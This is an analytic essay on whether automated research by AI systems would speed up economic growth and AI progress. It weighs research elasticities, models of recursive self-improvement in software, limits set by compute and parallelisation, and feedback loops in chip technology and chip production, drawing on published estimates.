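He also measures capital relative to output instead of per worker. Machines that merely keep pace with output then count as a result of whatever raised output, which answers the objection about induced capital. Income per person in America has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the 1950s, and his breakdown is roughly as follows:

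- capital adds nothing;
- education adds 0.5 points;
- a larger share of people in work adds 0.2;
- a rising share of people doing research adds 0.7;
- population growth, which supplies more researchers, adds 0.3;
- fewer barriers that keep talent and capital out of their best uses add 0.3.

Research accounts for half of the 2 points of growth. A similar, earlier calculation in Fernald and Jones's *The Future of US Economic Growth* attributes more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to education and rising research intensity together. The paper also makes a simple estimate of the elasticity by dividing productivity growth of 1.61 per cent a year by growth in research effort of 4.2 per cent, which gives 0.38.

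Charles Jones (2023) goes further in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*. He argues that in the very long run, growth in living standards depends entirely on growth in the number of people worldwide who are searching for ideas, because education levels and the share of people doing research can't rise for ever. But his model assumes that researchers produce the ideas behind productivity. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported when Bloom and colleagues use it, and the 50 per cent figure is only as reliable as the assumption.

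Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022) make a similar assumption in their estimate of the social return to all research, which Fieldhouse and Mertens quote as 67 per cent. It comes from dividing growth of about 1.8 per cent a year by research spending of about 2.7 per cent of GDP. The share of growth that this implies is 100 per cent, because the calculation credits research with all growth from the start. (They go on to allow for delays and for the equipment that new ideas require, and still find a large return.)

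The same 67 per cent return implies much less growth in an ordinary growth account. America's research capital has averaged about 13 per cent of GDP since the war. If all of it grew at 4.7 per cent a year, the annual increase would be 0.6 per cent of GDP, and a 67 per cent return on that is 0.4 percentage points of growth, about a fifth of the total again. The figure is 0.4 rather than 1.8 mainly because growth accountants assume that much of each year's research only replaces knowledge that has gone out of date. Nobody knows how fast knowledge goes out of date. Depending on the rate they assume, Fieldhouse and Mertens get an elasticity for government research from 0.09 to 0.18.

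### A thousandfold increase in researchers

Research's share of past growth is calculated from an elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of research. Research grew faster than ordinary labour over the past four decades, but by far less than the research-centred view predicts for the future. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, the past shares would not directly show the effect on growth, though the elasticities might still hold. With an elasticity of 0.12, a thousandfold increase multiplies output by 2.3, and with an elasticity of 0.3, by about 8. Spread over 20 years, that adds 4 or 11 percentage points to annual growth, which fits Erdil and Barnett's concession that fully automated research would add at least a few percentage points.

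Those who expect AI's effects to come mainly from wide use argue that AI would multiply other workers as well as researchers, since an AI able to replace scientists could do most other jobs too. The larger economy could also improve its methods through experience, without formal research. The question is then how best to use a given number of AI workers.

The next table applies their figures to that choice. It assumes that AI workers can do either kind of work equally well, that they all go to one or the other, that ordinary labour is 20 times as large as research labour, and that the stock of machines stays fixed. Each entry is the factor by which output multiplies.

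| Number of AI workers | All do ordinary work | All do research, elasticity 0.12 | All do research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of today's ordinary workforce | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Equal to it | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 50 times as large (a thousandfold increase in research) | 10.6 | 2.3 | 7.9 |

With an elasticity of 0.12, ordinary work becomes a better use of AI workers than research once the AI workforce is about three-quarters the size of the human one. With an elasticity of 0.3, the AI workforce has to be 18 times the size of the human one. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is therefore most likely to hold when there are a huge number of AI workers, and least likely to hold in the early years, when computing power limits how many can run.

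The table simplifies in favour of research by treating discoveries as immediate, whereas public research took 8 to 15 years to show up clearly in productivity. It also simplifies in favour of ordinary work by leaving out the limited supply of machines. Fifty AI workers for every human worker would soon run short of machines to operate, and if the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is below 1, their output would reach a ceiling, as it did in the bakery.

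The elasticities may not survive such a large change either. America's research workforce has grown roughly twentyfold since the 1930s, and nobody has seen it grow a thousandfold in a decade or two. A sudden crowd of researchers might mostly duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the elasticity in Jones's model would fall from a third to a sixth, and a thousand times as many researchers would raise output 3.2-fold instead of tenfold. Small entries in the growth accounts are also compatible with very large changes. Steam power added only 0.2 per cent a year to productivity for 20 years and then 0.38 per cent for another 20, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

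Research has also been much more effective in some fields than the average for the whole economy suggests. Jones reports that the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and the 2010s, yet chip density kept growing by 35 per cent a year. This gives a β of about 0.2, compared with 3 for the whole economy, and an elasticity of 5, compared with a third. Doubling the research effort on chips would eventually have multiplied their density by 32. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI software might be another exception, but argue against a software intelligence explosion on separate grounds.

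## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

If ideas for AI software run out more slowly than ideas in most fields, AI systems doing AI research could keep speeding themselves up on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues test this with Charles Jones's growth equation, applied to AI software:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

A is now the quality of AI software and E the effort to improve it. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas becoming harder to find. While people do the research, E does not depend on A, and a staff of constant size makes slower and slower progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of past software research support this.

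Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. The elasticities for the whole economy (a third) and for computer chips (5) are the same ratio for other kinds of research, though they include spending on equipment as well as on researchers.

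This step is simplest when the software makes AI cheaper to run. Better training methods make models smarter rather than more numerous, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion.

### Progress at three values of r

The table sets λ at 1 and assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace for language models.

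| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 1.35 times as long | the same | 0.79 times as long |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Software efficiency after one year | 3.4 times as high | 4 times | 4.9 times |
| After two years | 7.6 times | 16 times | 187 times |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

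For the first year, the three cases would be hard to tell apart from the results alone. With r at 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 29 months, which can't happen. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

A low r would not rule out a burst of progress either. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would speed up research at once, before any resulting improvements in AI fed back into the research. If that made the first doubling ten times as fast, a loop with r at 0.7 would still deliver the thousandfold gain in less than three years, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

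### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has yet fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from the period when people did the work. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort also grows steadily, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software efficiency doubled every six months and the number of researchers every nine, r would be 1.5.

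In 2024, before co-founding Mechanize, Ege Erdil worked with Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho on a survey of methods for estimating how research effort turns into ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that they looked at software because they considered it arguably the closest available proxy for AI research.

Eth and Davidson compared the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, they used OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or a halving every 16 months. For language models, they used an Epoch AI estimate of 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, and an informal analysis that found the cost of running a model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months. Some of that fall in cost came from cheaper chips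 and thinner profit margins, so they settled on about six months. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so r was probably above 1. The estimate of r depends heavily on the measure used. For the same growth in researchers, a halving time of 3.6 months gives an r 2.2 times as high as one of 8 months.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central values for three branches of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals extend below 1, so in those branches the data are compatible with a loop that fades.

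Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each branch. Depending on how broadly a branch is defined, this count can leave out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped or include people whose work did not. They also tried measuring AI companies' inputs. Each year, software efficiency at these companies roughly tripled, while computing power grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If computing power counts as two-thirds of the input and staff as one-third, r is just below 1. With a fixed stock of chips, r falls to about a third of that if extra researchers can't replace the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model on whether researchers can replace computing power.

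Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Companies bought far more chips over the same years, so some of what looks like software progress may have depended on them. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run it.

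Most of this work comes from a small group of people. Whitfill, for example, co-wrote the article with Ho, the paper with Wu and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. All three put r near or above 1, but this is weaker support than the same result from three separate teams would be.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's values would imply if they held after full automation and nothing else got in the way. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which put r at about 1.4. The calculation then runs as follows:

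1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months in all.

By then a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

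The weakest input is λ. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the Jones model normally assumes that λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the speed-up from 17 months to 23. If the first doubling also takes 8 months, as in the older Epoch AI estimate for language models, the speed-up takes about three and a half years. However, the calculation starts from today's pace, and millions of new AI researchers would presumably raise that pace at the outset, which would shorten the time.

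Software seems to have enough room to improve for the tenfold speed-up, which requires software about 360 times as efficient as at the start. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the remaining room at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a millionfold. They ran their model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. They guess that there is a 60 per cent chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten.

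Erdil puts the chance of a tenfold speed-up lasting some months at 10 per cent, and they put the chance of a similar but longer-lasting one at 20 per cent. These forecasts are closer than the argument between the two camps suggests, although theirs assumes that AI research has already been fully automated and his does not. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 METR survey in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration in effective computing power by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 per cent.

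### Fifteen per cent against nine

So far the argument has assumed that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already useful enough for the loop to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without more people or more chips. The condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, exceed 1:

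- how much software improves when research effort rises, which is r measured with chips counted as part of the effort;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They base the return to research on an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Research effort seems to have tripled each year too, since the staff of leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so the return is about 1. To estimate how software affects capability, they compare the index scores of many models with the computing power used to train them, and assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the chips. This implies that tripling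 software efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort without extra people or chips, so each point must raise effort by about 15 per cent, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

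The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the system card (the safety and capability report) for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point, so the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6.

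Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much a tool has helped them, and technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also describes workers' own tasks, and labour is only part of what goes into research. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

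But the recent figure may be well above the average. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 would have added 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and it is unlikely to have used so much without expecting a return. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project, the models did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

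The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of software progress differ so much. Keeping the other inputs the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (basic training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (basic training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
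| 10-fold (all kinds of software improvement) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues read the same result as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The evidence seems to show more clearly that systems are getting closer to the threshold than how close they are.

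METR's later finding that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate does not settle whether the acceleration would continue. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that rapid progress and a self-sustaining loop can each occur without the other. More chips or staff can speed up progress without strengthening the loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may at first be too slow to notice.

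Burtsev's model also covers loops that run through several companies. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. Neither company's own loop can sustain itself, but across both companies each unit leads to 1.1 more. A calculation for Anthropic alone could miss this, though Burtsev's scenarios are illustrations and he has not estimated how much companies learn from one another.

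### Limits that more chips would not remove

Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of researchers by dividing the number of tokens a company's chips can generate in a day by the number needed to do one person's daily research. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use around 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. This implies about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

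Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that 20 million AI researchers could all be useful at once. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it writes the same paper as the first. He also gives the example of a robot factory, whose output no number of engineers could double in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to wait for others. If only 100,000 of the AI researchers could work usefully at once, the other 19.9 million would add nothing.

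AI research has at least two such constraints. Experiments include calculations that depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments but do not make any one of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell gives the name parallelization technology to whatever raises the number who can work usefully at once, such as tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. He distinguishes three outcomes:

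- if the technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds;
- if it improves faster than AI in general but more slowly than the workforce, an explosion still comes, but later;
- if it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Past data can't show whether automated AI research would keep accelerating, because research has usually been short of researchers, so limits on how many could work at once seldom mattered. The equation treats λ as constant, so each doubling of researchers raises research output by the same proportion, however many there already are. Economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

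Trammell still expects automation to speed up innovation greatly. AI agents can share code and results without years of training, which could raise the limit a long way in one step. They can also improve their own judgement faster than people can, and a company could eventually make them think more differently from one another than members of a human team do. At present they are too alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He proposes looking for the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could then see when extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools change that.

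Training runs also cause delays, since they can last three months or more. A company can keep improving an existing model through further training, or use more efficient software to reach the same ability in less time. Eth and Davidson think these shortcuts could let progress keep accelerating. But a company must divide its efficiency gains between shortening the next run and making the next model better.

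In Burtsev's model, there is a limit to what additional researchers can achieve before the next AI model is ready. Suppose that each improvement leads to twice as much further improvement, but only after it has been built into a new AI model six months later. The effect can then double at most once every six months, however many researchers are at work, unless the cycle gets shorter.

The work that AI can't yet do also limits how much it can speed up research. If people must do a tenth of the work on a project and AI makes the rest 100 times as fast, the project goes about nine times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could make it go at most ten times as fast. Progress can keep accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, covering both software and chips, in which fast enough automation overcomes this limit.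 They add that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its software than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that need equal computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total efficiency less than doubles, because the other process still needs as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

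### Kinds of explosive growth

The only faster-than-exponential growth the equation allows is the kind that reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is because the equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real feedback loops proceed in steps, because a better system has to be built before it can do better research. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

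Ord distinguishes three kinds of growth. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In super-exponential growth the rate keeps rising, for example from 10 per cent in one month to 20 and then 30 per cent in the next two. Singular growth becomes infinite at a finite date, like the r = 1.5 column in the table. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with those above.)

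If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ray Solomonoff, an early computer scientist, imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, reaching infinite speed after four years. That requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely, since designing a better training method takes months and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. Some rounds take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the tools around itself, but gains from those would soon run out.

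He considers the following course plausible:

1. Human research produces steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and growth accelerates.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles at a faster exponential rate.
4. Software approaches its limits, and progress levels off.

Suppose that each round of research doubles software efficiency and that the rounds shrink from six months to one. Progress accelerates to six times its initial speed, then stays at that speed until it nears its limits. A tenfold speed-up would need shorter rounds or larger gains in each.

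This also affects what we can learn from the 15 per cent calculation. Whether growth becomes singular depends on its whole course, so a measurement over a few months can neither confirm nor rule it out, though a strong loop is some evidence for it. The same progress can also look exponential or steady depending on the scale used. Chess programs' ratings have risen at a roughly constant rate, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would give outsiders a better idea of how far progress could still accelerate.

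AI research could become dangerous without continuing to accelerate. If automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring the advances that human researchers would have made in a decade.

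## The need for computing power and chips

AI researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, which uses chips. If millions of automated researchers could make do with the tests that today's chips allow, one company could run the software feedback loop by itself. But if they need ever more tests, they also need ever more chips, which take mines, chemical plants, power stations and factories to make. AI could speed up that work too, but as Erdil and Barnett point out, only if firms used it widely in the chip industry and probably in the industries that supply it. Automated research would then depend on wide deployment, and the two views would largely merge.

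### How fixed chips could cap research

Their argument rests on the formula behind the bakery table. Let L be research labour, human or AI, and C experimental compute, both measured as multiples of today's amounts. If the two count equally, research effort is

E = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Barnett use 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With chips fixed at C = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

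1. ρ is −0.3/0.7, or −0.43.
2. As L grows, L^−0.43 shrinks towards zero, so the bracket approaches ½.
3. E approaches ½^(−2.33), which is the same as 2^2.33, or about 5.

An unlimited number of researchers could therefore do only five times as much research as today's researchers do. If computing power counts for two-thirds, the weight Ho and Whitfill gave it for AI companies, instead of half, the limit falls to 2.6 times.

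At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^½ × C^½, so every hundredfold increase in researchers multiplies research effort by ten, with no ceiling. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term grows without limit and can eventually account for nearly all research effort. The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's, with the stock of chips unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the researchers | A million times | Unlimited researchers |
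|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.909 | 18 | 109 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

Small differences just below 1 matter enormously if the number of researchers grows a millionfold, and much less if it grows a thousandfold.

Once effort reaches a ceiling, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the ceiling is five times today's effort, then under the growth equation, progress returns to its starting pace when software is 5^r times as efficient as it was at the start. That is a fivefold gain if r is 1 and nearly tenfold if r is 1.4. Erdil and Barnett don't show how they concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement, but this calculation gives the same answer.

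The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort could grow only as fast as the chips, and software efficiency grew in proportion to research effort (r = 1), software efficiency would also grow 3.3-fold a year, which is close to its recent rate. On those assumptions, automating AI researchers would produce a burst of progress, then a return to roughly the present pace.

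### Is AI research like a factory?

Of the kinds of software Erdil and Barnett have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They accept that this evidence suggests computing power is important but doesn't show whether researchers could substitute for it.

Tom Davidson answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He works out the same ceiling (about six, because he rounds ρ to −0.4) but thinks it is too low, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, design better ones and improve every piece of software involved. A washing-machine factory has few such options. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which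 puts the elasticity most likely between 0.83 and 1. His judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could still accept the low ceiling.

Davidson's objections to borrowing the figure from manufacturing seem stronger. The studies behind these estimates typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. If they are right, better staff alone would speed up progress by more than the supposed fivefold limit.

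Longer-run studies also find that inputs replace each other more easily. Davidson uses Charles Jones's explanation that when one input becomes plentiful, firms at first can't use it well, but later invent ways of working that can. For factories this takes years or decades. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, though they would presumably need experiments to find out which new methods were better.

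He puts the chance of a software explosion, which he defines as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, at 10 to 40 per cent even with limited chips. Erdil gives about a 10 per cent chance to a much less extreme event, a tenfold speed-up.

### An attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' past behavior. They assumed that a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and chips for the research it wants. When chips become cheaper relative to salaries, the company buys more computing power per researcher, and the size of that increase gives the elasticity. If researchers became ten times as expensive relative to computing power, a company with an elasticity of 0.7 would use five times as much computing power per researcher, and one with an elasticity of 2 would use a hundred times as much.

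They collected data on salaries, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. They then fitted two versions of the model. The first combines researchers with raw computing power. The second combines researchers with near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the company's biggest training run. The number of these experiments a company can run is its experimental compute divided by the compute used for that training run.

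| Data used | Elasticity with raw computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

When compute is measured as raw computing power, the main estimate implies that researchers can easily replace chips, and a software explosion needs only r above 1. When it is measured as near-frontier experiments, the elasticity is indistinguishable from zero (the model doesn't allow a negative one), which implies that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. They also calculate that at an intermediate elasticity of exactly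 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1, so r must exceed 3 if labour's weight is a third.

They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the last row of the table weakens the optimistic answer. Its elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a distant one at about 325 times today's research effort. The estimate is also too close to 1 to distinguish from it with these data.

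### Why the answer flips

A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, a company's staff and their salaries stay the same, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and the company's largest training run grows a hundredfold. The company buys a hundred times as much computing power for experiments.

- Measured in computing power, the price fell tenfold and the company used a hundred times as much per researcher. Since 100 is 10², the elasticity is 2.
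- Measured in near-frontier experiments, each now needs a hundred times the computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs as many per researcher as before, so the price had no effect and the elasticity is 0.

The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Taking account of the size of training runs changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. But the version that accounts for training runs uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. A later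 estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gives experiments 90 per cent of research computing power and final training runs 10 per cent.

Better software doesn't remove the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training run in the same proportion. Learning about large models from small ones would help. If a test a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this makes no difference to whether progress explodes. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, using ever smaller ones as models grew.

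Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity of substitution of zero, which would mean that extra researchers cannot make up for a lack of computing power. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers. At 0.7, a tenfold increase in researchers would have more than made up for losing half the experiments.

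Software has recently improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration in which better methods raise a model's ability only up to a limit set by its training compute. In that case, if the stock of chips stopped growing, ability would soon stop rising, however good the methods became. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large models because they kept buying more chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips, or an AI system told to improve itself on one, would have reason to look for methods that get the most from small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

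Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Theoretical work has not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that deals only with whether AI can replace human thinking in research, and leaves shortages of experimental compute to later work.

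### Experiments that could settle it

In their article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Groups with small budgets would do nearly as well if chips were easy to replace. They also propose scaling tests, in which researchers take methods that worked in small training runs and try them in larger ones. If the methods usually carry over, small experiments are enough and chips matter less. A third project would measure how much software progress comes from better training data, since an AI company can't necessarily produce good data by thinking harder. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing a method at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organisations could do it.

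Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying staff and computing power inside AI companies, and using AI agents in place of human teams to save money. An even cheaper method they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The managers' answers might not help much, because no manager could guess precisely enough to tell the possible elasticities apart. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises effort by 38 per cent if the elasticity is 0.7, by 41 per cent if it is 1 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. The differences are much larger with a hundred times the researchers, when effort is 3.7, 10 and 30 times as high. Tests with AI agents look more promising, because a company can run a hundred times as many agents for a few weeks but can't hire a hundred times as many people.

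### Did earlier automation speed up research?

Erdil and Barnett also cite past automation of research. Software libraries took over much of the programming in research, language models have recently taken over more, and laboratories have bought machines that save physical work. None of this produced a surge in science. They infer that research tasks depend on one another, so speeding up some still leaves progress limited by the others. They grant that this is only indirect evidence about whether researchers' work can substitute for experiments.

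Automation may have helped substantially even without a surge in progress. Libraries and laboratory machines may have been part of the growing effort needed to keep progress steady, and science might have slowed without them.

The evidence is also old, since the essay appeared only a month after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Earlier tools mostly helped people write code, whereas agents now carry out whole tasks. METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to AI. This suggests that partial automation has since brought a clear acceleration at one company, though nothing like an explosion.

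This acceleration is too small to show whether a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. To get 1.9 times the research effort from the same chips, a company needs 3.6 times as much research labour if the elasticity is 1 and 4.6 times as much if it is 0.7. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which falls between the two. Only a much larger increase in research labour would show which elasticity is closer to the truth.

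One result supports the idea that automation brings a limited gain and then stalls. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches. The agents' results came from a single run on a narrow task, and more capable models may make more progress.

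### AI that helps to make its own chips

If a shortage of chips slows software progress, AI could help to supply more. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers two feedback loops besides the software one. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures the most advanced chips) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the chips and the chip factories.

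The table gives Forethought's rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had automated all the work in a given loop. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | r | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

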